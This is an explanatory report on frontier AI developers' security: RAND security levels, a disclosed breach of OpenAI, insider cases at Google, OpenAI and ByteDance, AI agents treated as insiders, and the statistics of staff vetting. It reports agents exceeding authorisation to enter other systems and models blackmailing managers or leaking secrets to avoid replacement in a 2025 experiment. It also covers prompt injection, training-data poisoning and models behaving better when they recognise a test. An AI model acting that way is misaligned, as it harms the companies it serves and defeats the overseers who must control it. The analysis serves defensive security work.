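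In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticises two other developers more harshly. He writes that Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI committed to no specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He was judging the second version of each company's policy, so the criticism may be out of date. He also co-authored both RAND studies, so he is judging the companies by a scale he helped write. Each company's actual security may also be better than the minimum its policy sets.

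Outside estimates of developers' security are firmest for the lowest and highest levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already do what the lowest levels require. Nevo thinks the United States would be years from protecting AI systems against the most capable states if it had to start tomorrow. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether any developer is at SL3 or SL4, the levels that matter most for defending against criminals, insiders and ordinary state operations.

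In early 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from staff discussions about its technology. The New York Times, which reported the breach in July 2024, said the intruder hadn't entered the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Even so, an intruder who reads researchers' discussions may learn the kind of methods that RAND's later study identifies as a concern.

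In the second case, a friendly one, researchers from the security start-up Hacktron AI got into some OpenAI employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts on 25 July 2026, and through them into the company's private code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. They started from a weakness in outside software that runs OpenAI's public forum. To prove they had access, they submitted a harmless code change for review, then stopped and told OpenAI, which reportedly fixed the fault within 14 hours and paid them $6,500. They say they didn't study or download the code. Mediafax's *Război între AI-uri* reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident to the news agency AFP and said it had repaired the flaws. Neither account suggests that the researchers reached any model weights.

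Three people carried out this breach, which puts them much closer to OC2 than to a state on RAND's scale. The forum software used an out-of-date component, the sort of gap SL2 is supposed to close. The breach suggests that a state could also have reached the code, without reporting it to OpenAI as these three did. It doesn't show that the weights were at SL1, because RAND's levels apply to particular systems and OpenAI may guard its weights far better than its forum.

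The researchers also used Anthropic's AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 had struggled to find a way in, but the newly released Opus 5 produced a working attack in about three hours, according to Hacktron's account in Mediafax. The version of Opus 5 they used had looser restrictions for authorised security testers. RAND defines its attackers by people, time and money, and a model that does specialist work in a few hours gives an OC2 attacker some of the abilities of an OC3 attacker. A developer that reaches SL3 and stays there will probably stop fewer attackers each year.

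### The argument for SL5

The case for SL5 holds only if the weights account for most of the value, states want the weights and can take them, SL5 is achievable, and the protection is worth the delay.

Whether the weights carry most of the value depends on what the developer does with the model. If anyone can rent it, a state has easier options than stealing the weights. It can distil the model through fraudulent accounts, wait perhaps a year for an open-weight model to catch up, or steal the developer's methods. These are good reasons not to build an SL5 facility for a publicly available model, but they are weaker for a model that a developer keeps for its own research, because outsiders can't query it and so can't distil it. Waiting a year also sets a rival back further if the model is helping to build its own successors. The claim that the weights carry most of the value therefore holds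 best for the few models that Thiergart and colleagues have in mind.

There is good evidence that leading states could steal a model's weights. RAND lists severe breaches at Google, Microsoft, Iran's nuclear programme and several US intelligence agencies, and notes that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone. We can only infer that states would make stealing the weights a top priority, based on how useful the weights could be to them. A state runs only a handful of OC5 operations, so targeting a language model would mean passing up another target, such as an enemy's submarines. The maximum budget for such an operation would have paid for about five training runs of Gemini Ultra, at the estimate RAND cites, but a state may lack the chips or engineers to train its own model. RAND adds that states reuse their tools and contacts, so each further operation costs them much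 less than the total suggests. At least one state would probably try to steal a model that could do AI research, but a state is much less likely to spend a billion dollars stealing today's chatbots.

The third claim, that SL5 is attainable, is the weakest. *AI Security Priorities* calls protecting weights from the best attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation, while others thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone. Experts disagree too widely for anyone to be confident that eight layers are enough. RAND's list of breaches also includes US agencies, which is a bad sign because SL5 is partly modelled on the government's own Top Secret rules.

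Testing would help, but a private firm can't imitate a thousand specialists with secret tools. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every quarter to find their weaknesses. If these agencies kept failing, claims that those systems can withstand state attackers would become much more credible.

RAND asks only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations, and a system that stopped half of them would still be valuable. A model in daily public use is harder to defend than a closed research network because it has to keep sending out answers. RAND said in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

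Whether SL5 protects a developer's lead over its rivals depends partly on how long that lead is. A developer might be 12 months ahead of a rival state's companies and stand to lose the whole lead in a theft. If SL5 cuts the chance of theft this year from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, it saves 2.4 months of lead on average. SL5 would then preserve more of the lead than taking the risk if it slowed research by two months over the year, but not if it slowed research by three. These figures are invented, and they leave out the harm that a thief could do to everyone else with a dangerous model, which could easily outweigh a few months either way.

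A company has little reason to count that harm. Nevo argues that developers would bear only a fraction of it, and that any developer that spends heavily on security while others don't will fall behind. He proposes preparing the buildings, chips and procedures now and deciding later whether to use them, which he says doesn't in itself slow AI progress. He expects full-scale SL5 data centres to need tens of billions of dollars. But preparing requires much less confidence in the four claims than putting SL5 into effect today would, so it is the easiest version of the argument to accept. However, protection would begin six months after the decision, and a state that heard about the decision would have a strong reason to steal the weights before then.

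## Insiders, human and artificial

Even the most isolated network needs people to run it. A state that can't get through a facility's interlocking doors can look for someone who is allowed through them. Staff can also take a company's secrets without any state being involved.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is anyone whose authorised access would let them do harm, whatever they intend, so calling someone an insider isn't an accusation. The term covers the chief executive, an intern, a cleaner with a key to the meeting rooms, and a supplier's technician who logs in to repair the chips. It doesn't cover a hacker who steals an engineer's password, although the company's logs may look as if the engineer had logged in. It also excludes a former employee whose account somebody forgot to close, even though he still knows where everything is.

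Suppose an engineer uploads a document on training methods to her private account. If a rival firm or a foreign service is paying her, she is a recruited insider, and she may have taken the job on its instructions. A coerced insider acts because someone has threatened her or her family. A self-interested one wants the document for her own purposes, such as starting a company. An ideological one thinks the public, or her country, has a better claim to it than her employer does. A careless one wants to finish some work at home and hasn't thought much about the risk.

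All five uploads leave the same entry in the log, but the company can't prevent them all in the same way. Blocking uploads to private accounts works against everyone, at least until someone finds another route. The threat of prison may stop the self-interested engineer, but it does little to deter the careless one, who doesn't think she is doing anything wrong, or the coerced one, who is more afraid of somebody else. A coerced engineer might go to the security team if she expected help, but probably not if she expected to lose her job. Motives can also change. An engineer who takes files to start a company may later accept a foreign government's money, and by then the files are already on her laptop.

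### How insiders come to do harm

In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers describe a four-part "critical path" by which an employee becomes dangerous. It begins with predispositions, such as a history of rule-breaking or ties to people who might exploit the employee. Stress comes next, whether at home, at work or over money. The third part is concerning behaviour that other people can see, such as rows with colleagues or unexplained travel. The last is a poor response by the organisation, which may ignore the behaviour or react so clumsily that it makes things worse.

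For example, an engineer who has often ignored rules misses a promotion in the month his marriage ends. He starts insulting colleagues in meetings and logging in at three in the morning. His manager hopes it will pass, then loses patience and gives him two weeks' notice by email, without restricting his access. He spends the second week deleting the team's experiments. Without any insight into the engineer's personality, the manager could have talked to him after the first outburst, or at least restricted his account before sending the email.

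The model explains past cases better than it predicts new ones, because it works backwards from people who did harm. Many employees with a bad temper go through a divorce and miss a promotion in the same year, yet never steal anything. How accurately screening can identify the few who are dangerous is a separate problem. The model also fits people with a grievance better than it fits an ambitious engineer who is happy at work.

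Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, pay more attention to the organisation. Their *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) draws ten lessons from past failures. One failure involved Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Colleagues had heard his extremist remarks, yet his superiors wrote him favourable evaluations and the army promoted him. Bunn and Sagan conclude that an organisation shouldn't count on anyone to read warning signs properly. Reporting a colleague is unpleasant, and letting another unit deal with him is easier.

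Most of Bunn and Sagan's other lessons also concern comfortable assumptions, such as managers' beliefs that serious insider cases happen elsewhere, that background checks have solved the problem, or that staff follow the security rules. Managers also forget that insiders know the defences and may work together to get round them. Bunn and Sagan therefore advise organisations not to rely on any single protection, and to plan how to limit the damage when prevention fails. They chose cases that ended badly, so the guide can't show how often the same bad practices do no harm.

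### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. His work on software for its AI data centres gave him legitimate access to confidential files about their chips and systems. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he copied more than 500 of those files to a private account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He pasted their contents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The government later put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

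Google had many of the usual protections. It logged file transfers, limited the most sensitive files to staff whose jobs involved them, and compared badge records with login locations. Ding's job involved those files, so the limits on access didn't keep him out. In June 2022 a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and met investors there. By the end of May he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He told Google about neither company. Google told staff to report remote work from abroad, so if it knew about the trip, it had a chance to question him.

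Google first caught Ding after he uploaded more files to a second private account on 2 December 2023. When an investigator questioned him on 8 December, Ding said he had wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but didn't mention the earlier uploads. On the same day, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024), a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his American office to make it look as if he was there while he was in China.

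Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing on 14 December and resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. It also checked its surveillance footage and found the badge scans.

The search on 29 December used records Google already had, so investigators could have run it on 8 December and found the older files three weeks sooner. The delay mattered. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did it after signing the statement. Many Google employees may save samples of their work for innocent reasons, and the company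 can't treat each of them as a thief. But once it was investigating one engineer's uploads, searching for earlier ones would have taken little effort and needn't have harmed him if there were none.

On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His defence had argued that many Google employees and contractors could open the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected this challenge to Google's claim that it had kept the documents secret.

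On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage verdicts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Prosecutors had evidence from the autumn of 2023, including his application to a state-sponsored programme in Shanghai, but the uploads they relied on had ended that spring. Chhabria doubted that Ding's actions in the autumn could show what he had intended months earlier.

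The seven trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The judge thought the usual range of zero to six months was too lenient for such a brazen theft. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in compensation. He is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

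The surviving verdict against Ding fits a self-interested insider who wanted to build a company with his employer's designs, though a security team that remembers only the January headlines will think of him as a foreign agent. The critical path fits him only in part, since the public record shows plenty of concerning behaviour but no obvious grievance against Google. A team that looked mainly for unhappy staff could easily have missed him.

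### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan is at a much earlier stage. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged the OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with intercepting oral communications by secretly recording conversations. They haven't charged him with espionage or with stealing trade secrets. He has pleaded not guilty, and as of late November no court had decided whether he did it.

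On 30 September, OpenAI's staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was a small computer that costs $24 on Amazon, and someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there for about two days, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The company then put a camera in the room, and prosecutors say that it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב* reports that security staff found a similar device that day in an unattended bag that also held Alfozan's wallet and identity card. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket.

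The evidence from the room is incomplete. No camera filmed anyone installing the device, and OpenAI recovered no files from its memory card, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*. OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

In a November filing, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's own computer, including dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, some of which might contain trade secrets. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) reports that he allegedly sorted the recordings by date, renamed them by subject and had AI transcribe them. If the allegations are true, finding the device within two days was a smaller success than it first appeared,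 because the recording had been going on for weeks.

OpenAI's own records contained some of the earlier signs. Prosecutors say that between 17 August and 16 September Alfozan asked an internal AI tool about meeting rooms, including where outside partners usually met OpenAI's staff. The first of these questions came about six weeks before anyone found the device. Cameras also showed him near the executive room eight times in September. He allegedly asked for details of OpenAI's meetings with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*.

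OpenAI is hard to blame for missing these signs. Employees often ask where meetings are and walk past conference rooms. Alfozan was reportedly the company's only Saudi employee and was well known among Saudis in Silicon Valley, so his interest in its Saudi business wasn't strange. OpenAI probably had a better chance of catching him in the room itself. Only executives and their assistants could book it, but other people evidently still got in, and there was no camera inside until after the discovery. Locking the door or checking behind the television more often would have worked against a bug regardless of the nationality or job of the person who planted it.

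The alleged Saudi connections are the most disputed part of the case. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly encouraged Alfozan to come home and join a Saudi AI project, and that Alfozan said he would wait until his OpenAI shares vested. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors also say a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets his wife and baby used to leave the day after his arrest. Alfozan's lawyers say that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and that he had booked his own flight in advance. They describe him as an overly curious tinkerer who meant no harm, and one of them has urged people not to make assumptions about him because he is Saudi.

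The judges have been cautious too. Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October, calling the risk that Alfozan would fail to appear in court "significant", according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Chhabria, who presided over Ding's trial, reportedly doubted that Alfozan should stay in jail without evidence for a more serious charge. In mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

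At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had certainly found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. That doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier statement, since an engineer can have secret material for his work, but it makes further charges possible. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

When the Justice Department announced the arrest, the director of national intelligence spoke of protecting American technology from foreign threats, and the head of the FBI called such work a top counterintelligence priority. Six weeks later, the charge was still unlawful recording. The allegations could fit a recruited agent, a man who hoped to impress a future employer, or someone who liked eavesdropping. The motive may matter to the jury, but OpenAI can secure its conference rooms without knowing it.

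### Sabotage at ByteDance

Insiders can also do damage without stealing anything. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It said its commercial products were unaffected and that online claims of enormous losses were greatly exaggerated. ByteDance has an interest in making the damage sound small, but the people spreading the larger figures offered little proof.

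An intern needs permission to change code to do useful work, and that permission can be enough to ruin other people's experiments. Training runs also fail for innocent reasons, so colleagues may spend weeks looking for a bug before anybody considers sabotage. Recording who changed what and requiring a second person to approve changes to shared code make it much easier to tell sabotage from an innocent failure.

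### AI systems with a staff login

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as editing code or running experiments. To be useful inside a company, it needs much the same access as a new engineer, including an account and permission to read files. It therefore has authorised access that could cause harm, which is what makes a person an insider. The definition includes people who cause harm unknowingly, so it can also cover an agent whether or not the model has intentions.

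In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their own agents went beyond what anyone had authorised and got into other organisations' systems. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an earlier Anthropic experiment, gave 16 models from several developers access to email at invented companies. In some versions, the model could avoid being replaced, or achieve the goal it had been given, only by doing something harmful. Models from every developer sometimes blackmailed a manager or leaked secrets to a competitor. The scenarios deliberately left few other options, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would do this at work, but they do show that a company can't rule it out simply because the model is its own.

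Most kinds of human insider have a rough equivalent among AI agents. An agent that misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong folder resembles a careless employee. An outsider can "recruit" an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document it will read, or plant a fault in it earlier by tampering with its training data. A model whose training gave it goals that conflict with the company's would be closest to an ideological or self-interested insider, though researchers disagree about how likely such a model is.

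An agent can also extend the reach of a human insider. Alfozan allegedly used Codex, OpenAI's own AI tool, to get information about meetings, including the internal discussion around one Saudi visit. A colleague might have wondered why he wanted to know. If an assistant can read the whole company's calendars and messages and answers anyone who asks, every employee effectively has that access too. The assistant should only be able to look up what the person asking could already open.

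It makes sense to treat AI agents as insiders when deciding what they can access and who checks their work. An ordinary program follows steps that a person wrote and can check in advance, but an agent works out its own steps as it goes. Its developer can't be sure what it will do with its access, and faces the same uncertainty about a new engineer. Some people will object that software isn't a member of staff, and that when a program does damage, engineers repair the fault without asking about the program's loyalty. They will also object that calling a model an insider could let managers blame it for permissions that they granted. They are right about blame, so it makes sense to hold people responsible for what agents do.

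Limits on access work well for AI agents as well as for people, and are often easier to apply to agents. An agent can work with a new password for every task that expires after an hour, which an engineer would resent. A company can also give the agent a copy of one folder instead of the whole code base, and no internet access. Rules that require two people's approval need more care. If one copy of a model proposes a change and another copy approves it, the same flaw or hidden instruction may affect both. The second approval should come from a person, or at least from a different model.

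Continuous review can be applied to AI agents as well as employees. A company can record everything an agent does on its systems, which few employees would tolerate. It can also put the agent through the same invented temptation a thousand times, although a model may behave better if it recognises the test. The difficulty is the amount of material to review. If 1,000 agents each take 200 actions an hour and a person needs a minute to check each action, checking everything would take more than 3,300 people working at once. In practice, other models have to do most of the reading and pass doubtful cases to people, so the company also has to worry about whether those models miss things.

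Background checks designed for people work badly for AI models, which have no former employers, debts or relatives abroad. The nearest substitutes are records of a model's training data and the results of tests before it starts work. One advantage over human checks is that testing one copy of a model reveals something about all the others, because they have the same weights. However, any flaw the tests miss is also in every copy, so a thousand agents may fail in the same way on the same day. Each new version also needs testing, even if it keeps its predecessor's name and account.

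Deterrence by punishment hardly carries over from people to AI models. Ding was sentenced to prison and must pay more than $200,000, which may deter other engineers, but a model has no freedom or savings to lose. Threatening to replace a model could make matters worse, since the prospect of replacement was one of the things that prompted harmful behaviour in Anthropic's experiment. The company can shut down or retrain an agent, but this removes or changes only that agent, and there is no reason to expect it to deter other models.

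The last part of the critical path, the organisation's response, applies to agents with little change. A company that catches an agent opening files unrelated to its task shouldn't rely on the agent's explanation, any more than Google should have relied on Ding's signed statement. It should suspend the agent's access and search the earlier activity of that agent and every other copy before letting any of them continue.

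## Vetting staff, and what screening can detect

Vetting means checking a new engineer's documents, what other people say about her and what she says about herself, before she gets access to sensitive work and again while she has it. A developer has to rely on these sources because it can't test her over and over, as it can an AI agent.

### Background checks and clearances

An identity check establishes whether the applicant is the person named on her passport, and a history check compares her CV with the records of former employers, universities and courts. Questions about identity and history mostly have a right answer. A financial check looks for debts that might make a bribe tempting, and a check of foreign ties looks for relatives, business interests or regular contacts that another government could use to put pressure on her. Many honest people have such debts or ties, which show only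 that somebody could put pressure on them.

Most technology companies use commercial checks that typically cover only criminal records and past employment, according to *AI Security Priorities*. Investigators for a US government clearance also look into finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. Applicants fill in long forms, give fingerprints and may have to take a polygraph (lie-detector) test. They can face legal penalties for a false answer, whereas someone who lies to a private employer usually risks only the job.

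A developer can't obtain security clearances for its staff on its own. RAND explains that a candidate needs a government agency as sponsor and official duties that require classified information, which most engineers at a frontier developer don't have. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that existing hiring and clearance rules are too slow to bring outside AI specialists into government in a national security crisis.

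*AI Security Priorities* suggests two ways round this. The government could extend clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or carry out parts of the investigation, such as the check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. The experts consulted for the paper ranked government-supported vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness, but it didn't make their list of the ten most important priorities.

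The draft SL5 standard sorts staff into five vetting tiers. Staff in the lowest tier get baseline checks, while those in the top two are also interviewed, as are their referees. Only people in the top tier may enter the most protected area without an escort. Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company could feasibly get to a government clearance, and say developers may still need the government's help.

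Checks at hiring also go out of date. Linwei Ding began stealing from Google three years after he joined. *AI Security Priorities* cites his thefts as a reason for deeper vetting, but nothing in the public account suggests that a better check at hiring would have stopped him. The agenda also recommends repeating the checks periodically and whenever an employee's access changes significantly, which would have had a better chance of stopping him.

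### Current practice and false identities

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic told the newspaper that it runs strict personnel vetting and monitors insider risk. People who have worked in intelligence may recognise attempts to recruit a colleague that few engineers would notice. But these hires are little evidence of how well either company's vetting works. Judging that would require figures on how many people it flags and how many of those turn out to be innocent.

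In its 2026 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share sales, Anthropic said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Many of these risks may never happen, but Anthropic says this one already has. In that statement, it didn't say who sent the applicants or whether any were hired.

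North Korean operatives have obtained IT jobs at US companies with stolen identities and AI-generated images, according to *AI Security Priorities*. Some use "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps the company's laptops running at an American address so that a worker abroad seems to log in from there. A criminal-records check doesn't help, because it returns the clean record of the person whose identity the applicant stole. Meeting applicants in person, comparing their faces with their passports and handing them their laptops would work much better. These steps cost little, and hardly any honest applicant would fail them.

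Identity checks don't detect a spy who applies under her own name, or an employee whom a foreign service recruits later. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate insider risk and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom are spies, and its screening catches 80 per cent of spies but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It would catch 4 spies and flag about 250 innocent staff, so only about 1.6 per cent of the people it flagged would be spies.

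Before the check, each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. Afterwards, the chance is about 1 in 63 for those it flags and 1 in 4,700 for those it clears. A manager who assumes that a flagged engineer is probably a spy, because the check catches 80 per cent of spies, will be wrong about 98 times in 100.

The figure is low mainly because of the base rate, the share of all staff who are spies. If the company had 50 spies, the same check would flag 40 of them and about 248 innocent people, so 14 per cent of those flagged would be spies. With no spies, the check would still flag 250 people, and with five it would flag about 254. A security team that doesn't know the base rate therefore can't easily tell from the number of flags whether the company has five spies or none.

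### The polygraph evidence

The US government has long used polygraphs to screen staff in sensitive jobs. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from these whether the person is lying. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, includes a calculation for 10,000 hypothetical employees, 10 of whom are spies, the same base rate as in the example above.

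| Check | People checked | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged | Spies as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's check above | 5,000 | 4 | 1 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph set to spare innocent staff | 10,000 | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

An examiner can choose how strong a reaction counts as failing, but raising this threshold to spare more innocent people also lets more spies through. At the higher threshold, the polygraph classifies more than 99.5 per cent of the 10,000 people correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, because only 10 are spies.

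The council's calculation assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which the council thought was higher than the research supported for screening. At that level, a randomly chosen liar would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person nine times out of ten. All 57 studies the council used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes in which the liar had a particular recent act to hide. In screening, someone asked whether she ever revealed secrets to an unauthorised person may not know what counts as a yes. A trained spy might also learn to control the responses the machine measures.

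The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening staff. If agencies used them at all, a failed test should lead to a detailed investigation and not, by itself, to any action against the employee. The council thought polygraphs could deter people from breaking rules and prompt some to confess, but only as long as those people believe the test works. Managers who also believe this may relax their other precautions.

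A 1988 federal law bars most private employers in the United States from using polygraphs to screen staff, but the same trade-off applies to any imperfect search for something rare, including software that scores employees' behaviour. The trade-off also affects how outsiders should judge a developer's vetting. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* treats a low number of flagged staff, alongside thorough vetting and strong deterrence, as evidence that insider risk is under control. The stricter polygraph flags only 41 people in 10,000 and misses eight of the ten spies, so a low number is reassuring only if the developer can also show that its checks catch a good share of real offenders.

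### Adding a second check

Doctors face a similar problem when they screen for a rare disease, and they usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The developer could likewise give the 254 people it flagged a second, independent check that is just as accurate as the first. This would flag about 3 of the 4 spies in this group and 12 or 13 of the 250 innocent people. The share of spies among those flagged would rise from 1.6 per cent to about 20 per cent, and a small team could investigate 16 people properly. But the developer would miss nearly two of its five spies on average, instead of one.

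Independence here means that innocent people who fail the first check are no more likely than other innocent people to fail the second. This is hard to achieve. If the first check flags an engineer because she often travels abroad, and the second is an interview by someone worried about her travel, the company has mostly counted the same fact twice. If half of the 250 innocent people also failed the second check, the share of spies among those who failed both would rise to only 2.5 per cent. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine checks, but found no serious studies of how well this works in security screening.

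A good second check would therefore use a different kind of evidence. If the first check looks at an employee's background, the second could search the company's records for something she may have done, such as uploading files to a private account. Whether she did that is a much more specific question than whether she is trustworthy, and an innocent employee can often explain what the search finds.

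### Nationality as a criterion

The arrest of a Saudi engineer at OpenAI in October 2026 led commentators such as Sexton (2026), in *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?*, to ask about foreign staff in general. The case for treating nationality as a criterion applies even to loyal staff, because a government can threaten an engineer's parents or ruin her brother's business if they live within its reach. It can't easily do this to a colleague whose whole family lives in the United States.

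The Korea Times' *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) describes state-sponsored surveillance that Anthropic says it found on its service between January and July. The targets included Hong Kong democracy campaigners, Tibetans and Iranian opposition figures living abroad. This is good evidence that some states track people overseas, but because the targets were mostly dissidents and minorities, it is weak evidence of how often states pressure AI engineers. Anthropic lists such pressure as a risk in its SEC filing.

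A company that ignores nationality may lose only a little information, even if citizens of a particular state are more likely to become spies. Suppose that 1,000 of the developer's 5,000 staff are citizens of that state, including 4 of the 5 spies, which is a generous assumption. Flagging all 1,000 would catch those 4 spies along with 996 innocent people, so 0.4 per cent of those flagged would be spies, a slightly lower share than with the polygraph at its more sensitive setting.

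The company could instead use nationality only to decide whom to check. Running its original check on those 1,000 people would flag about 53, three of them spies, so it would have far fewer people to investigate than before. But it would no longer check the other 4,000, and a foreign service that learned of the rule could recruit among them. The rule would also miss an applicant using a stolen American identity.

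Suspicion based on nationality can also distort later checks. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may react to a polygraph as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. If managers single out Chinese staff and then treat their nervousness in an interview as new evidence, the interview isn't independent of the original suspicion.

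The Pentagon's vetting of academics shows how checking for foreign ties can use up reviewers' limited time. Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reports that a federal watchdog found two people overseeing more than 27,000 research awards, and that the Pentagon plans to add automated screening. Under the rules, writing a paper with someone in China isn't enough to lose funding, so a person has to work out what each link means. Former intelligence officials and academics told Military Times that software that gets the timing or nature of partnerships wrong could obscure real espionage. Some academics also fear a repeat of the China Initiative, an earlier federal campaign against research espionage.

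A developer that excluded researchers by nationality would also lose talent. How much is hard to estimate, because developers don't publish their researchers' nationalities and the available figures measure other things. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, that about 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a tracker by MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, which found that 38 per cent of authors at leading AI conferences had a first degree from China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Because the second figure is based on where people took their first degree, it includes some who have since become Americans and leaves out Chinese citizens who studied elsewhere. It also describes conference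 authors, not the staff of any particular developer.

Even so, a rule against Chinese staff would probably affect a large part of the field. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that pushing Chinese researchers out of the country could squander the American lead. Such a rule could also cause the kind of leak it was meant to prevent, because a researcher who moves to a Chinese company takes her methods with her. Excluding her would then mean a certain loss of know-how in exchange for a small reduction in the chance of espionage, which is a poor trade unless she has access to something much more valuable than what she already knows.

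### Discrimination and export-control law

US law sometimes forbids employers from treating staff differently because of where they come from, and sometimes requires them to. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by national origin, with a narrow exception for jobs that carry a federal security requirement. A separate immigration law protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination over their citizenship status, unless another law or a government contract requires it. A developer that rejected every applicant of Chinese origin would therefore take a serious legal risk, even if it described the policy as a security measure.

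Export-control law can require a company to treat employees differently according to nationality. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the government treats this as an export to that person's country. The company may need a licence first, and each application covers one employee. Just Security explains that citizens of partner countries can often rely on exceptions for certain technology, but that Chinese citizens have no comparable exception. For military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so the rules don't apply to an engineer with a green card and parents in Shanghai. A state could still pressure her as easily as it could a colleague on a temporary visa.

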